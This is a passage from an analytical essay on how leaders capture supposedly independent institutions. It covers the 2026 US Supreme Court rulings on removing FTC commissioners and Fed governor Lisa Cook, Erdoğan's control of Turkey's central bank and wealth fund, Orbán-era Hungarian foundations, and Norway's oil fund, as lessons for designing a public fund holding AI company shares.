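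In 1935, the justices avoided this conclusion by describing the FTC's work as partly legislative and partly judicial. Roberts answered that the commission writes binding rules, judges cases in-house and sues companies, and that all of this is executive power. He also doubted that independence takes the politics out of an agency, arguing that an agency the president can't control tends to fall under the influence of Congress instead.

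Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote in dissent that Congress had relied on the old rule for 90 years when building agencies, and would never have given them so much power if a president could command them. She added that neither she nor the majority could know whether the change would make government more accountable or more oppressive, and that this uncertainty was a reason to leave the choice to elected politicians.

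Roberts's argument depends on voters being able to punish a president who misuses an agency. They can do this in a healthy democracy, but a would-be autocrat who controls the regulators can use them against hostile broadcasters or an opponent's donors, which makes the next election less of a threat and weakens the accountability Roberts describes.

The president can probably now remove members of dozens of commissions at will, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). The ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter* did not settle whether the same applies to specialised courts such as the Tax Court, or to lower-ranking officials. Congress can still require a quorum or a supermajority before a commission acts. Such rules can slow a president down, but they can also leave the agency unable to act.

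### Why Cook kept her seat

In the second case, the Supreme Court voted five to four against letting Trump remove Cook while her lawsuit continued. Roberts, again writing for the majority, thought that accepting any one of the government's three arguments would let a president fire governors more or less at will.

The government first argued that courts could not review a president's finding of cause at all. Roberts answered that Congress had written a limit into the statute and that courts have to interpret it.

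The second dispute was over what counts as "cause." The government wanted it to cover any concern about a governor's conduct, ability, fitness or competence. Cook wanted to limit it to a short list of failings, such as neglect of duty, which would have excluded anything she did before taking office. Roberts rejected both definitions and called for a substantial reason. A court should consider how serious the alleged misconduct is, how closely it relates to the job, and whether it shows that the governor is unfit or the president just wants someone more agreeable. If governors knew they could be removed for any mistake, it would affect how they voted.

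Finally, the government argued that even if a governor's dismissal was illegal, a court could not keep her in office during the lawsuit and could at most award her back pay at the end. Roberts reasoned that this would let a president empty a seat for years without a good reason, and he held that judges can keep a governor in office while the case continues.

But Roberts decided the case on a much narrower point. The law entitled Cook to notice and a chance to respond before her dismissal, and a social media post telling her to resign gave her neither. She should have had an explanation of the evidence, a way to answer it and a deadline. The hearing could be brief and entirely in writing. He left open whether the mortgage allegation, if true, would be cause for removal.

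That still left the question of why the Fed's governors could have protection that the FTC's commissioners could not. The government had not challenged the Fed's protection, but Justice Clarence Thomas argued in dissent that it was unconstitutional, and Roberts responded by citing two early banks. The first Congress chartered the First Bank of the United States in 1791. The federal government owned part of it, but its directors answered only to private shareholders. At the Second Bank, chartered in 1816, the president appointed five of the 25 directors. Roberts concluded that the founding generation had wanted to keep politicians away from monetary policy, and that the Fed continues this tradition. He added in a footnote that the ruling might not cover new regulatory powers with little connection to monetary policy, so a fund with shares in AI companies would need its own precedent.

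President Andrew Jackson could not control the Second Bank of the United States, so in 1832 he vetoed the bill to extend its charter, won re-election and let the charter expire. Shielding directors from dismissal does little to protect an institution that needs the president's signature to continue.

### Barrett's objection

Justice Amy Coney Barrett had joined Roberts in the FTC case, *Slaughter*, but dissented in Cook's. She saw a serious tension between the two decisions. *Slaughter* had set a rule without exceptions for any agency that enforces the law against private parties. The Fed does this too, since it supervises banks and can seek large civil penalties from them. Barrett asked how history could support both that rule and an exception for the Fed, and whether other agencies might also qualify for an exception.

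Justices Thomas and Sotomayor criticized the exception for opposite reasons. Thomas wrote that the early banks were poor precedents for the Fed because they had no regulatory power, and that the Fed's designers had copied Germany's central bank. Sotomayor, who voted to keep Cook in office, accepted that the founders wanted to shield some functions from politics, but saw no reason why monetary policy should be the only one.

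Roberts replied that a tradition can develop along with the economy. The principle that mattered to him was that politicians should not interfere with monetary policy. Justice Brett Kavanaugh added that even temporary doubt about the Fed's status could cause turmoil in the American and world economies. These are good reasons to want an exception, but they don't show that the rule in *Slaughter* allows one, so Barrett's objection about consistency is hard to answer.

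Roberts and Kavanaugh were the only justices in both majorities, but the exception is probably safer than a five-to-four vote suggests. Barrett, Samuel Alito and Neil Gorsuch dissented mainly because they thought the Court was deciding too much too early, and only Thomas said the Fed's protection was unconstitutional. The Court had also signalled the exception in May 2025, when it called the Fed "uniquely structured" in a brief order. Justice Elena Kagan called that order a "puzzle", according to Axios' *What the Supreme Court has said* (2025), but she voted with Roberts a year later.

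### The second attempt to remove Cook

Roberts had said that Trump could try again to remove Cook with a proper procedure, and Trump tried again. The administration dropped its appeal on July 20 (Raw Story, *Trump abandons appeal after Supreme Court smackdown*, 2026). In August a White House aide gave Cook until the 26th to answer the allegations, and she replied that there was no legal basis for removing her.

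In October Trump set up a committee to investigate the allegations against Fed governor Cook and determine whether they justified firing her, according to Law360's *Trump Picks Panel To Consider Claims Against Fed's Cook*. Its members are White House appointees (Once, 2026, *Trump committee targets Fed governor Cook over mortgage fraud claims*). The administration calls it a "committee of inquiry", the name of a committee that President William Howard Taft convened before firing two customs officials. Roberts had mentioned Taft's committee in his opinion as an example of more procedure than the law requires.

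Both sides asked the judge in early November to pause the lawsuit, with the White House hearing still to come (Raw Story's *Trump sics ‘committee of inquiry’ on Lisa Cook* (2026)). Cook's lawyer has since said she isn't legally required to appear and won't take part unless the arrangements change (CBS News' *Fed's Lisa Cook won't participate in White House hearing without changes*).

A right to a hearing does some good even when the president picks the panel, because it delays the dismissal and forces the accusers to produce evidence that a court can examine later. But it can't stop a president who has already decided to fire someone. If Trump dismisses Cook again, the courts will have to settle what "cause" means. Graham Steele, a former Treasury official, told Semafor that it remains to be seen how a second attempt would fare.

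Even the least controversial limit on removing Fed governors is not entirely secure. In January 2026 the government's lawyer told the Supreme Court that the law protects them from removal over policy disagreements. Two weeks later Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent declined to tell Congress whether he agreed, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Declines to Draw Line on Removing Fed Member for Policy* (2026).

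### What kept Powell and Cook in office

Slaughter's case is the best available comparison with Cook's. Both women held legally protected jobs, refused to accept dismissal, sued and won in the lower courts. The Supreme Court suspended the order reinstating Slaughter, which kept her out of office while her case continued, but left the order protecting Cook in force. According to the Congressional Research Service, Trump has dismissed dozens of officials with similar protection since January 2025. Refusing to leave was therefore not enough to keep an official in office without judges who were willing to treat the Fed differently from other agencies.

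Cook's refusal to resign was still necessary. If she had resigned in August 2025, the courts would have had nothing to decide, and Trump would have had his extra seat. Because she refused, she has faced more than a year of litigation and public accusations of a crime. People who design institutions can rarely count on finding officials who will endure that, but they could arrange to pay those officials' legal bills.

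Financial markets probably mattered most through their effect on the judges. Kavanaugh wrote openly in his opinion about the fear of what investors might do, whereas nobody expected a financial crisis if the FTC lost a commissioner. The markets' effect on Trump is less clear. He backed away from firing Powell after markets fell in April 2025, but his tariffs were frightening investors in the same weeks, so it is hard to say how much of the fall was about the Fed. Markets stayed fairly calm when he dismissed Cook in August, and he did not back down.

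Tillis influenced Powell's case but not Cook's. His hold gave the White House a reason to want the criminal inquiry closed, though a judge had already damaged the inquiry by throwing out the subpoenas. His influence also depended on luck. He sat on the right committee, his party's margin there was narrow, and he had already decided not to seek re-election, so Trump could not threaten him with a challenger. He was the opposite of the dependent politicians whom Frantz and colleagues describe.

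Even so, the pressure may have changed how the governors voted. The Fed cut interest rates three times in the last four months of 2025. It might well have done so anyway, because the job market was weakening, but Drechsel's study of earlier presidents suggests that pressure can work without anyone losing their job.

The governors' staggered terms may have done the most to protect the Fed, though they attracted the least attention. If all seven terms had ended in 2026, Trump could have lawfully replaced the whole board without any court review. Because the terms were staggered, he had to fire someone to get a majority quickly, and a firing is public and can be challenged in court. That obstacle lasts until January 2028 at the latest, when the term Powell was serving ends and Trump can appoint a fourth governor without dismissing anyone.

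## Turkey: a central bank and a wealth fund under one president

Turkey's parliament rewrote the central bank law in April 2001, after a financial crisis in which the lira plunged and several banks failed. The central bank (CBRT) lists the main changes in its *Central Bank Monetary Policy Framework*. Stable prices became the bank's primary goal, and it had to support the government's plans for growth and jobs only where they did not conflict with that goal. The bank gained the right to choose its own tools, such as interest rates. Parliament repealed the articles that had let the Treasury and other public bodies borrow from the bank.

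The cabinet appointed the governor for a five-year term. Alomaliye's *Türkiye Cumhuriyet Merkez Bankası Kanunu* (1970), a consolidated text of the law, shows that the law still allows removal only if the governor breaks the ban on outside posts and business interests or becomes unable to do the work. The 2001 law also set up a committee to decide monetary policy and, according to TEPAV, a Turkish think tank, lengthened deputy governors' terms from three years to five. These rules help explain the bank's high score for legal independence in Binder's study.

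### How the switch to a presidential system changed the bank

In 2017 Turkish voters approved constitutional amendments that abolished the office of prime minister and gave its powers to the president. Hundreds of statutes still mentioned the prime minister and the old cabinet, so parliament authorised the outgoing cabinet to update them by decree. The resulting Decree-Law 703 took effect on July 9, 2018, the day Recep Tayyip Erdoğan took the oath under the new system.

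Much of the decree only replaced words, but this changed who held power. The central bank law had divided powers over the bank among the prime minister, the cabinet and officials who had to sign appointments jointly. Central Banking's *Erdoğan tightens grip on central bank with sweeping decree* reported that the decree gave several of those powers to the president. For example, he sets the governor's salary and settles disputes between the governor and the bank's board.

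The decree also made changes that the constitutional amendments did not obviously require. It deleted the governor's five-year term and the rule that deputies needed ten years of experience, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Turkey removes clause on five-year term for central bank governor* (2018). The text left unclear who would appoint the next governor, and for how long. A separate presidential decree then gave the choice to the president and set the term at four years, as Hürriyet Daily News' *President to appoint central bank governor for 4 year period* reported. Erdoğan also put his son-in-law, Berat Albayrak, in charge of a merged treasury and finance ministry. Investors had reason to expect these moves, because Erdoğan had promised before the election to tighten his grip on monetary policy, as Bloomberg's *Turkey Strips Government of Role in Naming Central Bank Chief* noted.

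The president now directly appoints six of the seven members of the central bank's policy committee: the governor, the four deputies and an outside expert. The seventh comes from the bank's board, which the shareholders elect, and the Treasury must own at least 51% of the shares. By comparison, an American president who waits for terms to end fills two of the twelve voting seats on the Fed's rate-setting committee in four years.

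Erdoğan can also leave seats empty. The CBRT's *Governing Bodies* lists only two deputy governors at the end of 2025, although the law provides for four. He filled two posts in February 2026.

### Five governors in under five years

Erdoğan has called high interest rates "the mother of all evils", according to the Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkey's top court limits Erdoğan's economic powers in ruling*. He has also argued that they cause inflation, whereas most economists think they reduce it. Five governors left Turkey's central bank between July 2019 and February 2024.

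| Governor | How they left | Interest rate at the time | Annual inflation that month | Lira per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murat Çetinkaya | Dismissed, July 2019 | 24% | 17% | 5.6 |
| Murat Uysal | Dismissed, November 2020 | 10.25% | 14% | 8.5 |
| Naci Ağbal | Dismissed, March 2021 | 19% | 16% | 7.2 |
| Şahap Kavcıoğlu | Replaced, June 2023 | 8.5% | 38% | 23 |
| Hafize Gaye Erkan | Resigned, February 2024 | 45% | 67% | 30 |

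The decree that removed Çetinkaya gave no reason, according to Gulf Today's *Turkey sacks central bank governor* (2019), but Erdoğan later said he had repeatedly told Çetinkaya to cut rates. Uysal, Çetinkaya's former deputy, cut them from 24% to 8.25% in less than a year. Eleven days after the dismissal, parliament passed a law that sent the Treasury most of the profits the bank had put in reserve. Argentina's government had likewise replaced a central bank governor before it changed the law to gain access to the bank's money.

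By November 2020 the lira had fallen to a record low, and Erdoğan replaced Uysal with Ağbal, a former finance minister who raised rates sharply. The lira recovered, but Ağbal lasted only four months. Central Banking's *Turkish president fires third central bank governor in a row* reported that Erdoğan dismissed him just over a day after the committee announced another large rate increase. Erdoğan replaced him with Kavcıoğlu, a former politician, and the lira fell sharply when markets reopened.

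Kavcıoğlu held rates steady for six months and then cut them from 19% to 14% by the end of 2021, while inflation was rising. The lira lost more than 40% of its value against the dollar that year. Official inflation peaked above 85% in October 2022. Expensive energy raised prices almost everywhere in 2022, but euro area inflation peaked at about 11%. Most central banks were raising rates while Turkey's was cutting them.

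The central bank law kept its for-cause rule throughout, but Erdoğan relied on the 2018 decrees, which treated the governor like any other senior official. No court kept a governor in office while judges decided which rule applied, and those he dismissed left at once, without the protection Cook had in the United States.

### Orthodox policy without independence

Erdoğan changed course in June 2023, within two weeks of winning re-election. He appointed Erkan, a former Wall Street banker, who raised the interest rate from 8.5% to 45% in eight months. She resigned in February 2024, blaming a smear campaign in the press. Her deputy, Fatih Karahan, took over and raised the rate to 50%. Inflation still reached 75% that May, Business Recorder reported. Business Recorder also counted five governors fired in five years. That count must include Erkan, although she resigned, which shows how hard it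 is to classify departures when using turnover to measure independence.

Karahan has now outlasted each of his four immediate predecessors. In October 2026 the bank cut its rate to 36%, having held it for five meetings because of the war in Iran, according to Gulf Times' *Turkish central bank raises inflation forecasts, pledges tight policy* (2026). Annual inflation was just under 30%, and a dollar cost about 50 lira. The bank also raised its end-2027 inflation target from 15% to 21%. Karahan said this did not signal easier policy, and in late November he again promised to keep policy tight until prices were stable (Hürriyet Daily News, *Central Bank to maintain tight policy, Karahan says*).

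Erdoğan deserves some credit for accepting high rates for more than three years. But the bank can keep rates high because the president allows it, and he could change his mind before the next election, as he did with Ağbal. The inflation people expect, which affects wages and rents today, depends partly on how likely they think he is to do so.

The courts have not removed this risk. The main opposition party challenged Decree-Law 703 in 2018, but the Constitutional Court did not decide the case until December 2023 and published its ruling in June 2024. It struck down the provisions that let the president dismiss governors early, and gave parliament a year to legislate. The Turkish Constitutional Court's *Press Release concerning the Decision Annulling Certain Provisions of Decree-Law no. 703* (2024) explains that many parts of the decree went beyond what parliament had authorised the cabinet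 to change. The court therefore objected mainly to how the government had made the rules, and did not hold that a president must never have such powers.

Erdoğan's officials used that distinction. His adviser Mehmet Uçum said Erdoğan could still dismiss governors, according to Central Banking's *Turkish court challenges president over governor dismissals*. The justice minister argued that the constitution itself lets the president appoint senior officials, Hürriyet Daily News reported in *Top court's ruling won't affect presidential powers, says minister*. The same ruling had struck down the president's power to appoint university rectors, but parliament restored that power in July 2025, according to Scholars at Risk (2025), a group that monitors academic freedom.

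The central bank's position is less clear, and nobody will know whether the court's ruling protects a governor until Erdoğan tries to dismiss one. The July 2026 text of the bank's law still marks the governor's five-year term as repealed, though a footnote records that the court annulled the repeal. TRT World reported that when Erdoğan appointed the two deputies in February 2026, he cited the presidential decree on senior officials as well as the central bank law.

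### A wealth fund without a surplus

Parliament created the Turkey Wealth Fund in August 2016, a month after a failed military coup. Sovereign wealth funds usually invest a surplus, such as income from oil. Turkey had no comparable surplus, so the government filled the fund with companies it already owned. A clause in an emergency decree of January 2017 let the cabinet transfer the state's shares to the fund, and parliament did not approve that clause until February 2018.

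By then the fund had already received state holdings including Ziraat, a large state bank, and BOTAŞ, which runs oil and gas pipelines, according to Mondaq's *Turkish Treasury's Shares in Public Companies Transferred to Sovereign Wealth Fund*. It also received 3 billion lira for three months from a fund that supports the defence industry. *Turkish Sovereign Wealth Fund* (Altan, Başgöz and Gülüm, 2017) explained to investors that the fund could borrow against its assets for large infrastructure projects.

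The Türkiye Wealth Fund's founding law, which the fund publishes in English, exempts it from the laws on public tenders, civil service employment and the Court of Accounts, which audits public spending for parliament. The fund pays no corporation tax, and creditors cannot seize its assets. It can also raise money without the permissions that other public bodies need.

The law does require a private firm to audit the fund's accounts, which at least three government-appointed specialists then review. Mondaq's *Turkey Introduces Sovereign Wealth Fund* describes the original design, in which the prime minister chose the specialists and they reported to the cabinet by the end of June. Decree-Law 703, which also changed the central bank law, replaced both the prime minister and the cabinet with the president. Parliament later moved the deadline to August, and in 2025 to November. Its budget commission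 now has until the end of January to discuss the reports, so it may not examine the 2025 accounts until January 2027.

### What the president gains by chairing the fund

In September 2018 Erdoğan appointed himself chairman of the fund's board and made Albayrak his deputy. As both president and chairman, Erdoğan was overseeing himself in most of the fund's internal checks. Najib Razak, Malaysia's prime minister until May 2018, had also held a formal role at a state fund, 1MDB.

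| Decision | Who makes it | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Moving state assets into the fund | The president | Nobody, under the fund's law |
| The three-year investment plan | The board, with the president in the chair | The president |
| The government audit | Specialists the president appoints | The president receives the report |
| The review in parliament | The budget commission | It relies on reports the presidency sends |

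Suppose a president wants a new petrochemical plant. If a ministry builds it, parliament has to approve the money, the ministry has to invite bids, and the Court of Accounts can examine the contracts. The wealth fund could instead borrow against its shares in a state bank and choose a partner under private law, and parliament might not see the figures until a year after the money was spent.

The law would let the president choose the fund's assets and approve its plan even if he weren't its chairman. As chairman, he also takes part in individual decisions, such as which company to buy and whom to borrow from, and he hears about deals before the public does. By chairing the board himself, he avoids depending on a minister or fund manager who might object to a project, or resign and explain why.

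The fund has since become a major owner of Turkey's phone networks. It bought 26.2% of Turkcell, the largest mobile operator, in 2020, and 55% of Türk Telekom in 2022. There were commercial reasons for both purchases, since shareholders had fought over Turkcell for years and Türk Telekom's previous owner had defaulted on its loans. Neither purchase proves that Erdoğan used the fund to reward friends or punish opponents, but outsiders can't easily check whether he did, because the usual public auditor has no access to the fund.

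The government has a serious case for the fund. The fund's legal purpose is to deepen Turkey's capital markets, use public assets productively and attract foreign money for large projects. Singapore's Temasek also began as a holding company for state firms, and a single professional owner may run such firms better than a dozen ministries. State firms can struggle against private rivals if they need a public tender for every purchase. The fund also cites its outside auditors and says it follows the Santiago Principles, a voluntary code for sovereign wealth funds.

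These arguments support commercial freedom for the companies, but they don't justify letting the president choose the auditors or chair the board. An outside accounting firm can confirm that a loan is recorded correctly without checking whether the borrower deserved it.

The Constitutional Court struck down some of the fund's exemptions in 2023 and others in June 2025. In January 2026, parliament passed new wording that exempts the fund and the companies it controls from most rules for public bodies. As with the university rectors, the president's allies could pass a new law after losing in court.

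### Which capture an AI fund would resemble

Erdoğan had to weaken the central bank in public because it had a known governor, a legal mandate and investors who watched every meeting. Each dismissal made headlines, the lira fell within hours, and food prices rose later. That did not stop him, but it probably contributed to his change of course in 2023.

The president faced far fewer obstacles at the wealth fund than at the central bank. The fund had no tradition of independence, and it was exempt from Court of Accounts audits from the start. The most important changes to its rules replaced words and extended deadlines, which few voters would notice. If the fund overpays for a company, the loss may stay hidden for years, possibly until after the president who approved the deal has left office.

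An AI fund would probably start out more like Turkey's wealth fund than its central bank, because it would be new and its founders would have legitimate reasons to ask for exemptions. AI companies guard trade secrets, public tenders are too slow for trading shares, and directors might learn things that affect national security. Each reason could justify a narrow exception, such as letting auditors read sensitive files in private. Turkey's law shows how much broader exemptions can become when the government that writes them also benefits from them.

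Even a carefully designed AI fund could later come under one person's control, as Turkey's central bank did. Turkey's 2001 law let the cabinet choose the bank's governor, which gave some protection because the cabinet's members had to agree. When the constitution changed, that power passed to the president. One person already heads the American executive branch, so a statute that let "the government" appoint an AI fund's trustees would give the president, from the start, the kind of appointment power that Turkey's president had gained by 2018.

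A president who wants to capture a protected fund has to dismiss an official or repeal a protection, and opponents can object. If Congress instead exempted the fund from audits by the Government Accountability Office and let the president chair its board in the original law, the next president would inherit those powers without having to dismiss anyone or repeal anything.

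## Hungary: public assets moved into foundations run by loyalists

Viktor Orbán was Hungary's prime minister from 2010 until he lost the April 2026 election. He and his allies moved public assets into foundations whose rules made the assets hard for auditors, later governments and voters to reach. They built new protections around these assets, whereas Erdoğan gained control of public money by removing the protections around it.

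### The central bank's own foundations

György Matolcsy, Orbán's economy minister, became governor of the Hungarian central bank (MNB) in 2013. A year later the bank set up six foundations to support education and research in economics. It gave them 266.4 billion forints in cash and property, roughly $1 billion at the time. Prosecutors said the money came from the bank's profits on foreign currency (Herczeg 2026, *Megszólalt az ügyészség az MNB-ügyben*).

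Central banks usually pay their profits to the treasury, and parliament then decides how to spend them. As governor of Hungary's central bank, the MNB, György Matolcsy could spend its money without parliament's approval. The State Audit Office of Hungary notes that neither the MNB's revenues nor the state budget limits what the bank can spend or transfer to its subsidiaries. The Fed's control of its own budget stops Congress from punishing it by cutting its funding, but in Hungary a similar freedom let Matolcsy give away public money.

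The foundations' policy was to invest in safe assets that produced regular income. In 2015 they created a company, Optima, to manage their money, and in 2019 they merged into a single foundation, PADME. A year later PADME put most of its money into a 20-year bond issued by Optima. On paper the foundation now held one bond from its own subsidiary, and Optima chose what to buy with the cash. Optima also raised 127.5 billion forints from the foundation of John von Neumann University and borrowed €170 million from banks. According to the State Audit Office, Optima managed nearly 500 billion forints, 407 billion of it from public funds.

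Optima's largest purchase was a controlling stake in GTC, a Polish property company. PADME's trustees approved the deal within hours on April 3, 2020, while the pandemic was pushing GTC's share price down. Optima paid about 9 złoty a share when the market price averaged 6.86, a total premium of almost 60 billion forints. The proposal promised a return of 11% a year, but dividends averaged 2%. By the end of 2024 the shares traded below 4 złoty, and the stake had lost 162 billion forints in value.

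The auditors published these figures in March 2025 and filed a criminal complaint. They found no rational economic reason for the network of companies and private equity funds that held the investments. PADME had no valid audited accounts for 2021, 2022 or 2023, and the chair of its supervisory board had warned that its solvency was "in imminent danger". The MNB, which was supposed to supervise the foundation, had received reports so incomplete that one described a decision worth hundreds of billions of forints without giving the amount.

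Losing money on property in a pandemic does not prove corruption, but Bloomberg's *Hungarian Central Bank Independence at Risk, Governor Warns* (2024) reported that the foundations had done deals through GTC with frequent business partners of both the Matolcsy and Orbán families.

### How independence helped to keep inspectors out

On March 1, 2016, parliament passed a bill that would have kept the foundations' spending secret for 30 years. Members had received it only the day before, according to XpatLoop's *Court Strikes Down MNB Secrecy Law* (2016). *Did Not Lose Their Public Asset Quality* (Berkes, 2016) recounts the defenders' argument that public money stopped being public once the MNB had donated it to a foundation. President János Áder refused to sign the bill, and the Constitutional Court struck it down within the month because the MNB manages public money and must account for it.

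The ruling did not lead to much scrutiny. Telex's *An inconceivable mistake* (2025) notes that the State Audit Office found the foundations in order in 2018. The European Central Bank (ECB) had concerns, but Portfolio's *Yellow card by ECB to Hungarian c.bank over foundations, programs* (2016) shows that it mainly wanted to stop the foundations from financing the Hungarian state, which European law bans central banks from doing. Checking for this was reasonable, but it would not have caught a bad property deal.

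Matolcsy and Orbán later fell out over inflation and government spending. In early 2024 the finance ministry proposed letting the MNB's supervisory board, where government appointees had a majority, examine the bank's investments and foundations. Matolcsy called this a "significant attack" on the bank's independence, and the forint briefly fell close to an 11-month low.

He had a plausible case. bne IntelliNews' *Hungarian central bank accuses government of trying to curb its independence* reports that the government wanted looser monetary policy, and that the bank objected that the board would also have to approve its larger expenses. The ECB asked for changes to protect the bank's independence, but judged that the board's new powers would be limited and would not affect monetary policy.

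The State Audit Office had already begun its own inquiry in 2023. Its president, László Windisch, recalled in *Válasz megkeresésre* (2025), a letter to an opposition politician, that opposition parties and media had called it pressure on the central bank. He denied any delay, but thought it fortunate that the reports came out after Matolcsy's term, given how markets might have reacted. Fear of the markets helped Lisa Cook keep her seat at the Federal Reserve, but in Hungary it made publishing an audit of a sitting governor seem dangerous.

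The good reason for keeping politicians away from interest rates does not apply to buying shares in a Polish property company. Matolcsy could invoke the central bank's independence for both because the same institution did both. An AI fund could avoid this problem by protecting its trustees' votes from political interference while giving outside auditors access to every contract and account. The president should not appoint the auditors, and they should have no power to give trustees orders. Otherwise, an audit could become another way to pressure the trustees.

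Prosecutors allege that Matolcsy tried to keep control of the money after leaving office. On February 28, 2025, his second-to-last working day, a private equity fund took over Optima's shares under what prosecutors call a sham loan agreement, meant to let him and his son keep investing the foundation's wealth. Atlatszo, a Hungarian investigative news site, reports that his successor, Mihály Varga, who had defended the oversight bill as finance minister, removed Matolcsy's associates from the foundation and the company.

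Police opened an investigation in February 2025, but the chief prosecutor took it over only after Orbán lost the election, as XpatLoop's *Legal Twist* (2026) reported. Police arrested Matolcsy in October 2026. He denies wrongdoing, according to Fortune's *Hungary arrests former central bank chief and longtime Orbán ally* (2026). In November prosecutors asked to hold him for three more months, according to YAC News' *Orbán's former central bank chief György Matolcsy held in massive corruption probe* (2026).

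### Universities and company shares under trustees for life

Orbán's government used foundations on a much larger scale than Matolcsy did. In 2020 it gave the Mathias Corvinus Collegium (MCC), a college that trained young conservatives, 10% stakes in the oil company MOL and the drug maker Gedeon Richter. DW's *Hungary* (2026) values the gift at about €1.3 billion.

In 2021 parliament passed a law on "public-interest trust foundations" and transferred 11 state universities to them, along with real estate and company shares. History News Network's *Hungary Transfers 11 Universities to Foundations Led by Orban Allies* valued the assets covered by that vote at billions of euros. By 2022 foundations ran 21 universities, according to Times Higher Education's *Hungary to rejoin Erasmus and ‘phase out’ university foundations*.

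The government appointed every member of the first boards for life. After one year, only the boards could choose new members (Science Business, *Orban election defeat brings hope Hungary's Horizon Europe ban will be lifted*). The trustees controlled their universities' strategy, property and finances. MCC's chairman was Balázs Orbán, the prime minister's political director (no relation). *Lázár János és Orbán Balázs alapítványa is megszűnt* (Tóth, 2026) linked another foundation to János Lázár, a senior minister. Even Áder, who had refused to sign the secrecy bill, had a foundation after he left the presidency.

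Hungary's constitution required a two-thirds majority to change the law on these foundations. In the 199-member parliament, that is 133 votes if everyone takes part. A party with 120 seats could form a government and pass a budget, but it could not replace any of the trustees.

The official case for the foundations resembled the case for an independent central bank. The 2021 law's stated aims were to make universities more efficient and have them serve the public regardless of who was in power. According to Wonkhe's *Nobody should believe that a party-state will spontaneously change*, the government also argued that it was responding to the universities, whose senates had approved the change by two-thirds majorities. A university that depends on a minister for money may well want some independence from that minister. Germany also has universities run by foundations, and politicians sit on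 university boards in several European countries.

But the government chose all the trustees itself, then gave them control over who would succeed them. If it had wanted to keep politics out of universities, it could have let their senates choose the trustees or given the opposition some of the seats. The senates' votes are also weak evidence of free consent, because the universities depended on the government for money at the time.

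### Why the EU's sanctions did not remove the trustees

The European Union could withhold money from Hungary, though it could not repeal a Hungarian law. In December 2022 its member governments suspended about €6.3 billion in planned funding and banned new EU funding commitments to the trust foundations, according to Amnesty International Hungary (2024). They also set 27 conditions for Hungary to receive money from a separate recovery fund. The EU later objected that the foundations violated academic freedom, according to Amnesty International Hungary (2025).

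The ban cut universities off from Erasmus, which pays for student exchanges, and from Horizon Europe, which funds research. Much of the harm therefore fell on students and scientists, while the trustees kept their seats. *Act LIII of 2024 amending Act IX of 2021* (Nemzeti Jogszabálytár, 2024) made trustees answerable only to the law and their foundation's deed. This rule would suit an impartial board, but it did not address how these trustees had been appointed. The sanctions had far more effect once Hungary had a government that wanted to get rid of the foundations anyway.

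### How a new government recovered the assets

Péter Magyar's Tisza party won more than two thirds of the seats in April 2026, so it could make legal changes that a party with 120 seats could not. On May 29 the European Commission agreed to release €16.4 billion in return for reforms that included phasing out the foundations (Times Higher Education's *Hungary ‘must change institutional culture’ in governance shake-up*). Part of the money had an August deadline, which gave parliament a reason to hurry.

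In June parliament used a constitutional amendment and Act XVIII of 2026 to dissolve the foundations and return their public assets to the state. CMS's *Hungary strengthens transparency and anti-corruption in bid for EU funds* (2026) cites estimates that the assets are worth about 3 trillion forints, or $9.5 billion at August's exchange rate. Private donors get back what they gave. Foundations without a university had to close by the end of August 2026, and those with a university have until August 2027.

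The state took 1,284 billion forints in assets from sixteen foundations without universities, including MCC, according to Grica's *Megszűnik 16 alapítvány* (2026). Three of the foundations had held three quarters of this. The government then divided the assets among its ministries, as Népszava's *Visszavette a Tisza-kormány a megszüntetett kekvák vagyonát, és szétosztotta a tárcák között* (2026) reported. Lawsuits may follow (PCh24.pl's *Węgry* (2026)).

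For the universities, the Act returned the founder's powers to the government until their foundations close. New trustees serve four-year terms, renewable once. They must win an open competition and pass vetting by the State Audit Office, and university senates help assess the candidates.

Hungary shows that a new government can undo even strong entrenchment, but the conditions there were unusual. Magyar needed a landslide, and the electoral system helped him by giving the largest party a bigger share of seats than of votes. With 60% of the seats, he would have had to persuade the trustees to leave or bargain with Orbán's party.

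The speed of the reversal also carries a risk. Zsuzsanna Szelényi, a foreign policy expert and former member of Orbán's party, describes a "post-illiberal trilemma", as DW reported. The new government has to repair the damage quickly, prevent a populist comeback and keep strictly to constitutional rules, and these aims can conflict. Two thirds of parliament can now easily dissolve any foundation, whether it is honest or captured. Whoever wins the next election will directly control the assets that have gone back to ministries.

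### Who fills the first seats

Long terms, self-renewing boards and two-thirds rules preserve whatever board exists when they take effect, so they protect loyalists after an election defeat as well as honest trustees under a new leader. Suppose a government has appointed all nine trustees of a fund, and its opponents then win an election and govern for four years. If no trustee dies or resigns, the number the new government can replace depends on how the terms work.

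| Rule for trustees | Old government's choices still in place | Seats the new government has filled |
|---|---|---|
| Life terms; the board fills vacancies | 9 | 0 |
| Nine-year terms, one ending each year; the government appoints | 5 | 4 |
| Four-year terms, all ending together; the government appoints | 0 | 9 |

Life terms are the safest choice in the table if an honest government is followed by an autocratic one, but the worst if the old government packed the board. The people who write the rule can't know which will happen. Allowing removal for cause doesn't solve this, because a loyalist who obeys the letter of the law can't be removed that way.

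Staggered terms like those at the Fed are a reasonable compromise because they slow a new leader down while letting voters who keep choosing the same party eventually change the board. However, a board that starts with nine loyalists would still have a loyalist majority four years after the government that chose them lost power.

A better protection is to divide the first appointments among groups that don't answer to the same leader, such as the government, the opposition and an outside body. Entrenching a board is much less dangerous when no single party chose it. A two-thirds rule could also be delayed until two different parties have governed and left the board in place. Until then, an ordinary majority could change the board, for better or worse.

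The same problem would arise if a government put its AI shares in a trust. American presidents often take office with their party in control of the Senate, so Senate confirmation alone would not stop them from filling the board with loyalists. If Congress gave the first trustees long terms and let them choose their successors, a president's allies could keep voting the public's shares for decades after the president lost the next election.

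## Norway's oil fund: how the money is kept from politicians

Norway saves its income from oil and gas in the Government Pension Fund Global, usually called the oil fund. Parliament created it in 1990, and the government made the first deposit in 1996. It is the world's largest sovereign wealth fund and was worth $2.2 trillion by May 2026, Fouche reported for Reuters. Norway's government appoints most of the people who oversee the fund, as Hungary's government did for its foundations. But Norway's rules leave those people few ways to use the money for a politician's friends.

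### From parliament to the trading desk

Legally, the fund is an account at Norges Bank, the central bank. Under the *Act relating to the Government Pension Fund*, it cannot hold rights, take on debts or go to court. Norges Bank accepts the deposit and invests an equal sum in its own name. The fund has no board of its own, so a leader could not make himself its chairman, as Erdoğan did at Turkey's wealth fund. He would have to gain control of it through the central bank.

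| Who | What they decide | Who chooses them |
|---|---|---|
| Parliament (the Storting) | The law, and every withdrawal | Voters |
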